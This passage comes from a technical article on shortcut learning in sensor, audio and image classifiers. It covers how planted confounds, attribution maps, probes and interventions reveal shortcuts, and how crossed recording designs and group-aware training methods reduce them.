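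The test classes were absent from the main training, so the networks could learn to associate pigs with church bells only from the labelled examples. A classifier could likewise learn to associate wind with cycling when engineers adapt it to a new site, as in the fibre study, if the few recordings of cycling all come from one windy morning.

The mixtures are simpler than real recordings because the target and the background never shared a room or a microphone. The mixtures vary the background noise *N* in the earlier equation for speech, but not the effect *H* of the room and microphone on the target. A method that does well on SpurAudio could still fail when that effect correlates with the class.

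### A spike in a robot's walk

Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, planted a much simpler confound. They took 40 two-class datasets from a standard archive and added a spike to the first value of every training recording in one class. They left the other class and the test recordings unchanged. The spike clearly impaired a ResNet-18 network on 24 of the datasets. On GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements, test accuracy fell from 90% to 49%, about what one would expect if the network relied only on the spike and so put every test recording in the same class.

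Their detection method uses gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if one input value changed slightly. For each class *c* and time *t*, they average the gradient over the class's *n* training recordings and ignore its sign:

*δ*(*t*, *c*) = |(1/*n*) Σ ∂*L*/∂*x*ₜ|

The score for the class is the largest *δ* divided by the sum of *δ* over all times. A high score means the network's output for that class is unusually sensitive to one moment. With a threshold of 0.15, the method flagged the class with the spike in 19 of the 24 datasets and flagged no class in the original data.

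It also flagged the class without the spike in four datasets. Ibarra and colleagues count these flags as errors, but they may be correct, because a network can recognise both classes from the first value if only one of them has a spike there.

The 0.15 threshold is harder to defend because it is far stricter for long recordings than for short ones. If the gradient were spread evenly, a recording with 24 values would score 0.042 and one with 900 values would score 0.001. One unmodified class of 24-value recordings scored 0.146, just below the threshold. Ibarra and colleagues also report no scores for the 16 datasets in which the spike had no clear effect. Those datasets would be the best test of whether the method detects a learned shortcut or merely a spike in the data.

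The dataset they examined in more detail comes from a Sony AIBO, a dog-shaped robot, which walked on cement and carpet while an accelerometer recorded its forward and backward motion. Each recording has 65 values, and the training set has only 27 recordings. The spike added at the start of every carpet recording imitates a sudden forward movement.

With the spike added, the score for carpet rose from 0.051 to 0.176, while the score for cement barely changed, from 0.057 to 0.061. The largest gradients were at the start of the recording, and the test loss stopped improving earlier than it had without the spike. Only the spike differed between the two training sets, so this is reasonable evidence that the network trained with it had learned to use it.

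Twenty-seven recordings are enough for that demonstration but little more. Ibarra and colleagues trained the network once on each version of the data, and with so few recordings, a different random start could change the gradients noticeably. Repeating both runs many times would show how much of the rise in the score was due to chance. If several recordings came from the same walk, the data contain even less independent evidence than the number of recordings suggests.

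Overfitting is also likely. Each recording contains more values than the dataset has recordings, so even a linear rule could usually fit random labels perfectly. High training accuracy and poor test accuracy would therefore not by themselves indicate a shortcut. The dataset is also too small to represent a realistic confound, which usually has exceptions. If the spike matched the class 90% of the time, only about three recordings would break the pattern.

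Planted shortcuts also mislead classifiers trained on larger datasets. In *Right on Time*, Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) used only datasets with at least 1,000 training recordings and averaged their results over five runs. In each class's training recordings, they either replaced a short stretch with a wave specific to that class or added a faint wave to the whole recording. On one machine-fault dataset, the short wave reduced a convolutional network's test accuracy from 99% to 74%, and the faint one reduced it to 87%. A second network's accuracy fell from 98% to 53% with the short wave and to 72% with the faint one.

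The faint wave resembles the confounds in real sensor data more closely than a spike does, because room noise, sensor drift and the hiss of a wet road usually last for the whole recording. The gradient score would probably miss such a confound, because the network could detect it at any time and no single moment would stand out. The score could also miss the coughs, because they came at a different moment in each utterance and averaging over the recordings would spread their effect across many times.

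## What feature-level analysis finds and what it misses

Engineers who have not planted a confound themselves do not know where in a recording to look for one. Many start with the finished classifier and existing recordings, and apply feature attribution or a probe. Feature attribution scores each input feature by how much it contributed to the model's output. A probe is a second classifier that tries to predict the site, device or weather from the features. Neither method needs new recordings, but their results are easy to overinterpret.

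### Shuffling one feature at a time

To compute permutation importance, an analyst measures the classifier's accuracy on test recordings, shuffles the values of one feature among the recordings while leaving the other features in place, and measures accuracy again. If *A* is the accuracy before shuffling and *A*ⱼ the average accuracy after several shuffles of feature *j*, the importance of that feature is

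*I*ⱼ = *A* − *A*ⱼ

In the wet-ground example, the best classifier used only the ground condition and was 90% accurate. Shuffling the ground condition breaks its link with the class and lowers accuracy to 50%, so its importance is 40 percentage points. Shuffling the target cue changes none of the answers, so its importance is zero, and anyone who saw both values would have found that the classifier was relying on the ground instead of the target.

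A real classifier may receive the energy in a couple of dozen frequency bands rather than a single "wet ground" feature. Tyres hissing on a wet road raise the energy in several of these bands. Suppose three bands each reveal wetness perfectly and the classifier takes a majority vote among them. Shuffling any one band has no effect, because the other two still agree. All three bands then have an importance of zero, as does the target cue, although the classifier relies entirely on wetness.

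Shuffling the three bands together, so that each recording receives all three values from one other recording, brings back the 40-point drop. Analysts can therefore avoid this problem by grouping features that measure the same thing, but they may not know which features to group when nobody suspects the confound.

### Dividing the credit

SHAP handles overlapping features differently. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a payoff among players who earned it together. The features are the players, and the classifier's output for one recording is the payoff. The program reveals the features one at a time, notes how much each changes the expected output, and averages over every possible order. For *d* features, the score of feature *j* is

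*φ*ⱼ = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that excludes *j*, and *v*(*S*) is the expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The scores add up to the difference between this recording's output and the average output. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so programs usually estimate the scores from a sample.

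Suppose the wet-ground classifier outputs a probability that averages 0.50. It gives 0.31 for a target on dry ground with the cue present, and the detector misses the target. If the program reveals the ground first, the expected output falls from 0.50 to 0.17, and the cue then raises it to 0.31. In the other order, the cue raises it to 0.64 and the ground lowers it to 0.31. Averaging the two orders gives −0.33 for the ground and +0.14 for the cue. An analyst would see that the detector missed this target because the ground was dry.

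These scores assume that the program fills in an unknown feature with values from randomly chosen recordings. Another version of SHAP takes the values only from recordings that match the known features, which avoids unrealistic combinations but can give a nonzero score to a feature that the classifier never uses. For example, the classifier that outputs 1 for wet ground and 0 for dry ignores the cue. But 370 of the 500 recordings with the cue are on wet ground, so revealing the cue first raises the expected output from 0.50 to 0.74. For a recording with the cue on dry ground, the ground gets a score of −0.62, and the cue gets +0.12 only because it is correlated with the ground.

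Redundant features also dilute each other's scores. In the three-band classifier, the bands share 0.5 of credit for a wet recording, so each gets about 0.17. If 25 bands voted, each would get 0.02, and a single feature with a modest effect could rank first. Adding up the scores within a group of related features solves this, again provided that the analyst knows which features belong to the group.

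### SAGE and the Wi-Fi failures

SHAP explains one output at a time. SAGE extends it to a whole dataset by measuring how much each feature reduces the classifier's loss. It uses the same formula with a different payoff:

*v*(*S*) = E[ℓ(*h*₀, *y*)] − E[ℓ(*h*ₛ(*x*), *y*)]

Here E is an average over recordings, *h*₀ is the model's average prediction, and *h*ₛ is its prediction given only the features in *S*. A feature's SAGE score is positive if the feature improved the predictions and negative if it made them worse.

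Guarino and colleagues used SAGE to find out why their Wi-Fi activity recogniser failed on new people. Each input contained 347,900 numbers, which gave the signal strength at four antennas and the phase differences between them for 994 subcarriers and 50 packets. They added up SAGE's importance scores by antenna, subcarrier and position in time. They then compared a network trained on all three people with networks trained on two people, which reached at most 65% accuracy when tested on the third.

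In the network trained on everyone, signal strength accounted for nearly all the feature importance and phase for almost none. Guarino and colleagues call signal strength a "leaky shortcut" because it depends on the person and the room. In the networks tested on a new person, the important antennas varied from person to person. In one case, the antenna that was least important in the network trained on everyone contributed most to the errors.

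The accuracy results do not support calling signal strength a shortcut, at least for new people. Networks that received signal strength generalized better to a new person than the network that received only phase. Phase helped slightly when the room or the receiver's position changed, but the SAGE analysis did not cover those tests. SAGE may have correctly identified what the network relied on, but a heavily used feature can also be the best available measurement of the target.

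Guarino and colleagues also found that almost every subcarrier had negative importance in the recordings that the network misclassified, and concluded that it had misread the frequency information. But misclassified recordings can have negative scores whatever caused the error. With five equally common activities, an average prediction has a loss of about 1.6. A wrong answer that gives the true activity a probability below one in five has a higher loss, so the scores for that recording must add up to a negative number. The pattern across antennas is more informative, because selecting misclassified recordings does not determine which antenna contributes most to the negative total.

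### Gradient maps

Analysts of images and spectrograms often use gradients instead, because a neural network can calculate them for every input value at once. The simplest map shows the size of ∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ, the gradient of the class score *f* for each input *x*ⱼ. Integrated gradients, a common refinement, follows the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input *x*′, usually all zeros, to the actual input:

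(*x*ⱼ − *x*′ⱼ) × ∫ ∂*f*(*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ⱼ d*t*, with *t* from 0 to 1

Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of a convolutional layer, weights each by its average gradient, adds them together and keeps the positive values. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels.

Inspecting a map for each of 10,000 recordings is impractical, so some analysts cluster the maps. They shrink them to a common size, measure how similar each pair is, group the similar ones and look at a few from each group. If most maps for worn bearings highlight bursts of rattling but one group highlights a steady hum, the hum is worth investigating.

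In a study of titanium alloy, Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University used maps to distinguish two networks with similar accuracy. Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* describes the study, which appeared in *Communications Materials* in October 2026. When X-rays pass through a metal, its regular layers of atoms scatter them into bright spots or rings called Bragg reflections, whose positions depend on the crystal structure. The networks had to estimate how much of the alloy was in each of two crystal forms, alpha and beta.

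The researchers first trained both networks on ordinary photographs, then trained one of them on simulated diffraction images as well. They fine-tuned both on the same kind of real data, using only 250 images. Attention maps and robustness tests indicated that the network trained without simulated images relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the other relied on the Bragg reflections.

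Comparing two networks gives stronger evidence than examining one. A map might highlight bright reflections only because they are bright, but brightness alone cannot explain why the maps of two networks differ on the same type of image. The robustness tests also matter because they changed the images and did not depend on how anyone interpreted a map. The background could have predicted the alloy's composition if, for example, the researchers had heated one sample in steps while recording it.

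### A watermark that appears in every map

Maps gained part of their reputation from a 2019 study in which Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP on a classifier of horses and cars. The maps highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared mainly in one class. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether the maps would have highlighted the watermark anyway.

The experiment used three versions of a collection of 9,600 cat and dog photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark covered the same part of the image in 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the second, the watermark appeared in half the pictures of each class, and the third had no watermark. Convolutional networks were trained on each version and tested on all three. The table gives the AUROC.

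| Training pictures | Tested with watermark linked to class | Tested with watermark in half of each class | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark linked to class | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Watermark in half of each class | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermark | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks in the first row learned a shortcut. Only they did much better when the watermark was linked to the class, and they lost 0.133 when it appeared equally often in both classes. A useful attribution method should therefore give the watermark much more importance in those networks than in the others.

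Clark and colleagues tested five methods, including integrated gradients, a gradient-based form of SHAP and two versions of LRP. They divided the average importance of pixels in the watermark area by the average over the whole picture. This ratio was about 1 for pictures without the watermark and about 2 for pictures with it, no matter how the researchers had trained the network.

The presence of a watermark in the test picture accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio (R²), depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been linked to the class or evenly distributed in training accounted for only 2% or 3%. The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without watermarks.

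An edge-detection filter, which involves no trained network, produced similar maps. Reversing the brightness code, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low, left the pictures and the networks' accuracy essentially unchanged. But for gradient-based SHAP and one version of LRP, adding the watermark now lowered the importance of that area instead of raising it. The same happened with integrated gradients in the networks trained with watermarks. For integrated gradients, the reason is probably that, with a baseline of zeros, the formula multiplies the average gradient by the pixel's value, so a bright pixel coded near zero is assigned little importance.

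Clustering the maps would probably not have helped. When Clark and colleagues extracted the main pattern of variation from all the maps of watermarked pictures, the watermark was clearly visible no matter how the network had been trained. An analyst who clustered the maps could easily have found a "watermark group" in a network that had learned no shortcut.

The maps were partly right about the networks, though. The AUROC of networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.898 to 0.871 when half the test images had one, so the unfamiliar logo did affect their output. A map may correctly highlight something that affects a network's output without revealing whether the network learned to associate it with a class. Clark and colleagues also found that every method placed slightly more importance on the watermark after training in which it was linked to a class. The difference was consistent,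 but far too small to show whether a single network had learned that link.

A second experiment varied the brightness of whole pictures, with a similar result. When brightness was linked to the class in training, the AUROC fell from 0.968 to 0.643 once the link was removed. For four of the five methods, the importance given to brightness depended mainly on how bright the test picture was. The exception was deconvolution, which passes the output back through the network to the pixels. It gave extra importance to both darkened and brightened pictures only when brightness had been linked to the class.

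These experiments used one type of network and the methods' default settings, so other combinations might do better. For sound, the nearest equivalent of a bright watermark is a loud frequency band. Tyre hiss could stand out in the maps of a classifier that does not use it, while a faint electrical hum that separates the classes could barely appear. Bolaños's method for naming shortcuts in sound silences parts of a clip instead of using gradients, but an unexpected silence can itself disturb the classifier.

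*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applied the image equivalent of the drum experiment's silencing measure to maps of defects in semiconductor wafers. Removing the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest lowered a convolutional network's confidence by only 0.03 to 0.14. For a small vision transformer with a different pixel-ranking method, removing the top 5% lowered confidence by 0.36, and removing the top 20% lowered it by 0.59.

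Grad-CAM may have selected the wrong pixels, or the convolutional network may have had so many redundant clues that no small group of pixels mattered much, as with the three frequency bands. The comparison changed both the network and the mapping method, so it cannot show which explanation is correct. The check also cannot distinguish shortcuts from legitimate features, since removing either can lower accuracy.

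### When the background has a legitimate use

A feature can be useful to a classifier without carrying any information about the class. Suppose one microphone records a bearing and the noise of the hall, and a second records only the noise. Subtracting the second signal from the first leaves the sound of the bearing. The second microphone would get high importance under any of these methods, yet its signal alone would not predict the class if the hall were equally noisy for worn and healthy bearings. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Removing it would make the classifier worse with no benefit.

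Clark and colleagues suggest combining the full classifier with a test of each feature on its own. If the noise microphone alone cannot predict the class, it is probably a suppressor and not a shortcut. This check can miss features that are informative only in combination, as in the two-bit problem near the beginning.

Background importance in pictures raises the same difficulty. In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that a sound classifier relies mainly on the object. They generated six datasets of pictures showing 82 German traffic signs. Three datasets placed each sign in its usual surroundings, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside, and the other three used random surroundings. The datasets also varied in how far the camera was turned away from the sign.

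For each picture, they calculated how much of the positive importance lay on the sign. With Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by hiding blocks of pixels, the share for one network was 0.659 after training with random backgrounds and 0.633 after training with backgrounds linked to the sign's class. The share was higher with random backgrounds in eight of nine comparisons using Kernel SHAP and seven of nine using Grad-CAM, where the largest difference was much bigger, at 0.128. Linking the background to the class increased the importance of the background, but not reliably enough to judge a network from one score.

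Task design had an equally large effect. The sign's share of importance was 0.027 to 0.080 higher in networks trained only on round, only on triangular or only on rectangular signs than in networks trained on all shapes. Sielemann and colleagues suggest that a network uses the boundary between sign and background to recognise a shape, and needs it less when all the signs have the same shape. This seems plausible, although the single-shape networks also had only 25 classes to distinguish, which may have changed their behaviour in other ways.

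Background importance is therefore not a fault in itself. But we can't tell from these data how well it would reveal a serious fault, because none of the networks had one. Replacing the usual backgrounds with random ones lowered accuracy by at most about 0.1 percentage points, and accuracy stayed above 99%. Traffic signs are designed to be easy to recognise, and a classifier would have much more to gain from background cues if it had to detect something faint, such as the rattle of a worn bearing.

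### What a probe can recover

A probe starts from a suspected condition, such as the recording site, instead of a list of features. Let *z*ᵢ be the features of recording *i*, or the activations of one of the classifier's internal layers, and let *s*ᵢ be the recording's site. The analyst trains a new classifier *g* to minimize the average loss ℓ(*g*(*z*ᵢ), *s*ᵢ) and tests it on held-out recordings. If *g* identifies the site better than chance, *z*ᵢ contains information about it.

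The probe can succeed even when the original classifier does not use the condition. For example, a detector for the wet-ground data might respond only to the target cue. Wet ground and the cue both usually accompany a target, so they agree in 740 of the 1,000 recordings. A probe given only this detector's answers could correctly predict whether the ground was wet in 74% of recordings, compared with 50% for guessing. Running the probe separately on targets and non-targets removes this effect, because the cue is equally reliable on wet and dry ground within each class.

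Spadon, Renaud and Aravindan (2026), in *When Big Data Becomes a Curse*, followed that precaution with 908,072 underwater recordings from 20 monitoring stations off Atlantic Canada. They labelled each recording by whether a ship had reported its position within 50 kilometres, and summarised the sound with five numbers, including its total energy and its spectral flatness, which measures how evenly the energy is spread across frequencies. They then tested whether a random forest could identify the station, using separate probes for recordings with and without a ship nearby.

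Each probe was trained on one season and tested on the other, in both directions, using the 18 stations active in both. The stations were recognisable by sound, but only weakly. Average recall was 15.9% with a ship nearby and 16.4% without, compared with 5.6% for guessing. With so few stations, the true figures could plausibly be as low as 7% or as high as 27%.

A probe given the same five numbers identified which of two hydrophone models had made the recording, with average recalls of 74.1% and 85.6%. But 17 of the 18 stations had switched from one model to the other between the seasons, so the probe may have recognised the season or some other change in the equipment. The station probes also had to work across this change of hydrophone, so the 16% station result may understate how easily a classifier could recognise a station within one season.

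Spadon and colleagues say that these probes do not establish a shortcut in a ship detector. They also trained a detector on 54,507 of the recordings. Its AUROC was 0.661 with a random split and 0.612 on stations absent from the training data. The gap could mean that the detector had learned to recognise stations, but does not prove it. That explanation is plausible because ships were near in fewer than 1% of the recordings at the quietest deployment and in almost all of them at the busiest.

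But the researchers took at most 750 recordings of each class from each of 38 deployments. Complete sets would have given 57,000 recordings, so most deployments must have contributed both classes in equal numbers. A classifier using only the deployment's identity would have been right at most about 52% of the time, so most of the gap probably has another cause. The detector may have learned how ships sound at each station, and they sound different at a new one. Or the random split may have put recordings of the same ship or storm in both the training and test data.

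Information that a probe can recover may also contribute little to the decision. Of the five numbers, a hydrophone's sensitivity most directly affects total energy, but shuffling total energy lowered the detector's AUROC on new stations by only 0.010. Shuffling spectral flatness lowered it by 0.114, which reduced the detector to chance level. Some of that drop may occur because spectral entropy, another of the five, measures something very similar to flatness, so shuffling one without the other creates combinations that no real sound has.

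A failed probe also does not prove that the condition is absent. Five summary numbers discard most of a recording, so a network that receives the full sound could recognise stations that this probe confused.

### Changing the condition

*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond the probe. A photoacoustic scanner sends pulses of light into the body, and the tissue that absorbs them expands slightly and gives off ultrasound, which is used to form an image of the blood vessels. The study used images from four scanners, including several of the same type, and from two studies of peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs.

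A probe network identified the scanner with 100% accuracy. If the two studies used different scanners, differences between the studies may have helped it, but the images evidently contained enough information to tell the scanners apart. The researchers then trained networks to diagnose the disease on image sets that varied in how strongly scanner and health were linked. When the link was present, the networks used the scanner as a shortcut and made biased diagnoses. The probe alone could not have established this, because it did not test what a diagnostic network would do with the scanner's traces.

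Analysts can also apply the intervention to a finished classifier's test data. In the wet-ground example, switching the ground from dry to wet with the cue unchanged raises the probability of a target by 0.67, while switching the cue on raises it by only 0.28. Neither figure depends on how the features were correlated in the original collection. Redundant bands cannot hide the effect, because a real change in the ground alters all of them together.

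*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) used this approach on pictures. A diffusion classifier tests which class description best helps an image generator reconstruct a picture. Unfavourable background colours and textures lowered its accuracy by 15 to 19 points from 91.4%, and removing the background lowered it to 81.3%. A conventional image classifier reached 97.1% without the background, about the same as on the original pictures.

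Those drops show that the diffusion classifier depends on the background, but not that it learned to associate particular backgrounds with particular classes. The classifier sums reconstruction error over all pixels, so a large background can outweigh a small object even when the two are unrelated. As with the hall noise, the direction of the errors would help distinguish a learned association from this effect of size.

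The table ranks the kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| An attribution map highlights the condition | The output may respond to it | Brightness, loudness, or use as a suppressor |
| A probe recovers the condition | The information is available | The classifier may not use it |
| A target-removed test, such as one on silence, gives accuracy above chance | The data contain a usable confound | This classifier may not have learned it |
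| Accuracy falls on a shifted test | The classifier depends on something that changed | A changed or hidden target signal |
| Changing only the condition moves answers towards its usual class | The classifier uses the condition | Side effects of the change |
| Training with a stronger link produces more of those errors | The link in the data taught the classifier to use the condition | Other differences between the training sets |

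The order can change with the quality of the test. A careful comparison of maps from two networks may be more informative than a shifted test in which the site, season and device all changed at once. Attribution and probes also help researchers choose what to change, since nobody can test every possible condition.

Changing the condition realistically is often the hardest part. Added hiss may not sound like a wet road, and real water also changes the vibration of a footstep, so the changed footstep rather than the background could alter the classifier's output. Recording a patch of ground with nobody on it, before and after wetting it, avoids both problems. In the example, the classifier's probability of a target would rise from 3% to 69%, although neither recording contains a target.

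## Recording designs, data splits and training methods that reduce shortcuts

Retraining can change how a classifier uses existing recordings, but it can't add new ones. In the wet-ground example, 900 of the 1,000 recordings fit the rule "wet means target", and only the 100 in the minority groups contradict it. Most training remedies either give those 100 more influence or try to simulate more like them. Collecting more real recordings from the minority groups is usually more reliable.

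### Recording every class under every condition

In a crossed design, a team records every class under every condition that it can control or wait for. The original wet-ground collection already has 500 wet and 500 dry recordings, so a crossed design changes only how the team divides them among the classes.

| | Original collection | Crossed design |
|---|---|---|
| Targets on wet ground | 450 | 250 |
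| Targets on dry ground | 50 | 250 |
| Non-targets on wet ground | 50 | 250 |
| Non-targets on dry ground | 450 | 250 |
| Accuracy using wetness alone | 90% | 50% |
| Accuracy using the target cue alone | 80% | 80% |

Wetness doesn't predict the class in the crossed collection, so the most accurate classifier uses the target cue. However, the best score falls from 90% to 80%, and collecting the data takes more work because the team has to record with and without the target in both wet and dry weather. Each added condition multiplies the number of combinations, and two classes, two ground states, three sites and two devices make 24. The team can spray the ground with water instead of waiting for rain, but this doesn't reproduce the sound of rain or the cooler air.

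The closest measured evidence comes from photographs. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) used Waterbirds, a standard dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They kept the number of training pictures fixed and varied the share of each class that had the unusual background. The test pictures showed the same birds on both backgrounds.

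| Share with unusual background | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Landbirds on water | Landbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 83% | 98% | 98% |
| 25% | 74% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 5% | 46% | 91% | 78% | 99% |
| 0% | 22% | 94% | 34% | 99% |

At 50%, a crossed design, the background made almost no difference. At 25%, it still changed accuracy on waterbirds by 16 percentage points, so a partly balanced collection helps but doesn't remove the shortcut. Crossing also lowered accuracy for waterbirds on water, from 91% with the 5% mixture to 83%, because the water no longer helped the network recognise them.

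If a team can't record every class at every site, recording each class at many sites may help. In *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) placed handwritten digits on photographs and gave each digit its own set of backgrounds, so the background always revealed the digit. Hidayat then tested small networks with the backgrounds swapped between digits. Accuracy was 37.5% with four backgrounds per digit, 71.3% with eight and above 91% with 32. A larger network needed 64 backgrounds to pass 90%, presumably because it could memorise more of them.

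Adding recording sites weakens a shortcut only when the network has to learn each site's background separately. The backgrounds of 32 unrelated sites may be hard to memorise, but wet sites all share the same hiss, so adding more of them wouldn't weaken the wetness shortcut.

Crossing protects against conditions the team has thought of. Randomising the recording order also protects, on average, against gradual changes nobody has noticed, as in the randomised EEG trials, but randomisation works poorly with few recording days. If a team has two wet days and two dry ones and picks two at random for recording the targets, wetness will match the class perfectly one time in three. The team should therefore cross the known conditions first, then randomise the order within each combination.

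Randomising can also be slow. Recording ten gases 20 times each takes nine gas changes if each gas is recorded in a single batch, but 180 on average if the order is random. A compromise is to record each gas in four runs of five and put the 40 runs in random order, which needs at most 39 changes. The team must then keep each run entirely in either the training data or the test data.

Logging the weather, site, device and time lets researchers check the design afterwards. The log should cover the weather of the preceding days, because ground can stay wet long after rain. It should also include amplifier settings, sampling rates and file formats, which differed between classes in the elephant and dementia recordings.

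### What a grouped split cannot catch

Neighbouring recordings may come from the same hour and microphone position, and may capture the same passing bus, so a grouped split is a fairer test than a random one.

*Audio-Based Pedestrian Detection in the Presence of Vehicular Noise* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) used recordings from a courtyard without vehicles and from a roadside on the same university campus. The researchers divided each collection at random and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on moments with pedestrians and the accuracy on moments without them.

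| Training recordings | Tested in the courtyard | Tested at the roadside |
|---|---|---|
| Courtyard | 71.7% | 66.5% |
| Roadside | 64.8% | 69.2% |

Each detector lost 4 to 5 points when tested at the other place. Random splitting may explain some of that loss, because it could have inflated the scores within each place. The roadside recordings come from four sessions of about 40 hours, so holding out one session at a time would be a fairer comparison. If the roadside detector's accuracy fell to about 66.5% on a new roadside session, the change of place would not have reduced the courtyard detector's accuracy.

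A grouped split can't expose a confound that every group shares. Suppose a team records at ten sites and, at each one, makes 90% of the target recordings on wet ground and 90% of the non-target recordings on dry ground. A classifier that uses only wetness will score 90% on every held-out site. The fixed daily order in the odour dataset creates the same problem for a split by day. These splits test whether a classifier works at a new site or on a new day, but only under the same collection habits.

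Reporting each site's score separately can help expose a shortcut if the usual pairing differs at one or more sites. If the pairing holds at nine sites and is reversed at the tenth, the wetness classifier will score 90% at each of the nine and 10% at the tenth. The average, 82%, is high enough to hide the failure at the tenth site. If all the sites share the same pairing, the team needs new recordings that break it.

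### Reporting accuracy by group

A report should give the number of test recordings and the share classified correctly for each class under each condition, because averaging over classes or conditions can hide a shortcut.

Kim and colleagues report results separately with and without vehicles nearby. The detector trained at the roadside scored 67.5% when vehicles were present and 71.0% when they were absent. These are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on each class, so 67.5% could mean that the detector was right about two-thirds of the time in both classes. It could also mean that the detector found 85% of pedestrians but correctly rejected only half of the moments without pedestrians, as it might if it treated traffic as a sign of people. Reporting the accuracy on each class, with and without vehicles, would distinguish these cases.

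Kim and colleagues also tested both detectors on vehicle sounds from another collection. Across six kinds of vehicle sound, the courtyard detector's average probability of a pedestrian ranged from 0.69 to 0.86, compared with 0.56 to 0.69 for the roadside detector. The researchers suggest that training with traffic had reduced false alarms. But the roadside detector also gave lower probabilities for speech (0.65) and harps (0.71) than the courtyard detector, which gave 0.94 for both, so its outputs may have been lower for most sounds, not just vehicles.

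Accuracy on a small group should be reported with a confidence interval as well as a percentage. If a classifier gets eight of ten dry targets right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. With 80 right out of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. Both ranges assume independent recordings. Ten windows cut from one walk are closer to one recording than to ten, so ranges that count each window separately will be too narrow.

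### Training with labelled groups

When the minority groups exist but are small, a team can give them more weight. If *G* is the number of groups and *n*₉ the number of recordings in group *g*, group reweighting minimises

(1/*G*) Σ₉ (1/*n*₉) Σ ℓ(*h*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

where the subscript 9 stands for *g* and the inner sum covers the recordings in that group. In the wet-ground data, each dry target then counts nine times as much as each wet one. The weighted collection has the same balance as the crossed design, but still only 50 different dry targets. A large network can memorise those 50, and once their loss is near zero, a ninefold weight makes little difference. Group subsampling instead keeps 50 recordings from each group and discards the other 800.

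A method called GroupDRO concentrates on whichever group has the highest average loss:

minimise over *h* the largest value, among the groups, of (1/*n*₉) Σ ℓ(*h*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

In practice, the program gives every group a weight. After each training step, it increases the weights of groups with high losses and uses the weighted loss for the next step. If the classifier misses dry targets, their group's weight increases until the classifier improves on them or does worse on another group.

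Just Train Twice (JTT) does not need the condition to be labelled in the training data. It trains a network briefly, finds the recordings it misclassifies, and trains a second network with those recordings counted many times. If the first network has learned the shortcut, its mistakes should mostly be minority recordings. Engineers still need some recordings with labelled conditions to choose JTT's settings.

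Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting (DFR), takes a network trained in the ordinary way, freezes every layer except the last, and fits a new last layer to a smaller dataset with groups of equal size. This assumes that the network has already learned features of the target but gives them too little weight.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) compared these methods on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a dataset of cars with two planted confounds. Each score is for the group on which that method did worst. The methods in the last two rows change the background or other confound in every training picture.

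| Method | Labels needed for the confound | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.1% | 20.0% |
| JTT | Validation pictures | 80.6% | 71.2% |
| GroupDRO | Training pictures | 86.3% | 80.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | Pictures used to fit the new layer | 92.2% | 86.9% |
| Exact replacement of the confound | None, but someone must know what to replace | 94.0% | 94.1% |
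| Replacement by an image generator | None | 80.0% | 72.0% |

These are large gains, but Alavi used the same optimiser for every method and always kept the final version of the network, which may suit some methods better than others. The ranking of the methods also changed with the data. On one version of Spawrious, a set of dog pictures, GroupDRO reached 80.1% and last-layer retraining 71.9%, while JTT scored slightly below ordinary training.

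Last-layer retraining can fail when a network hasn't learned the target well. Alavi trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four planted confounds, each of which matched the class 95% of the time. On the worst group, last-layer retraining scored 43.6%, and a network trained with all four confounds randomised scored 70.9%. A variant that froze the original network and retrained its last layer on edited pictures scored 19.0%. The same variant scored 95.7% on another dataset when it used a network already trained on ordinary photographs. Many sensor classifiers are trained from scratch on small datasets, so they may resemble the cat and dog network more closely.

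*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that, in the networks it examined, shallow layers contributed most to encoding the confound, while deep layers contributed most to losing information about the target. Changing only the last layer can't restore information that earlier layers have discarded.

How much training methods help also depends on the strength of the correlation in the training data. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compared several methods on test data in which that correlation was reversed. On a set of artificial digits, the methods brought no substantial improvement when the training correlation was 85% or weaker. At 95%, most raised AUROC by roughly 5 to 10 points. Results on chest X-rays were less consistent.

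### Mixing backgrounds and matching rooms

Background mixing imitates a crossed design by giving training examples new backgrounds without changing their labels. For sound or vibration, a program can add a quiet stretch from a randomly chosen recording to an example, much as SpurAudio mixed its clips.

If the program could replace the ground condition at random in half of the wet-ground recordings, wetness would match the class in 70% of them instead of 90%. The best classifier would then rely on a target cue instead of wetness if the cue were right 80% of the time, but not if it were right only 65% of the time. Replacing the condition at random in every recording would remove the correlation.

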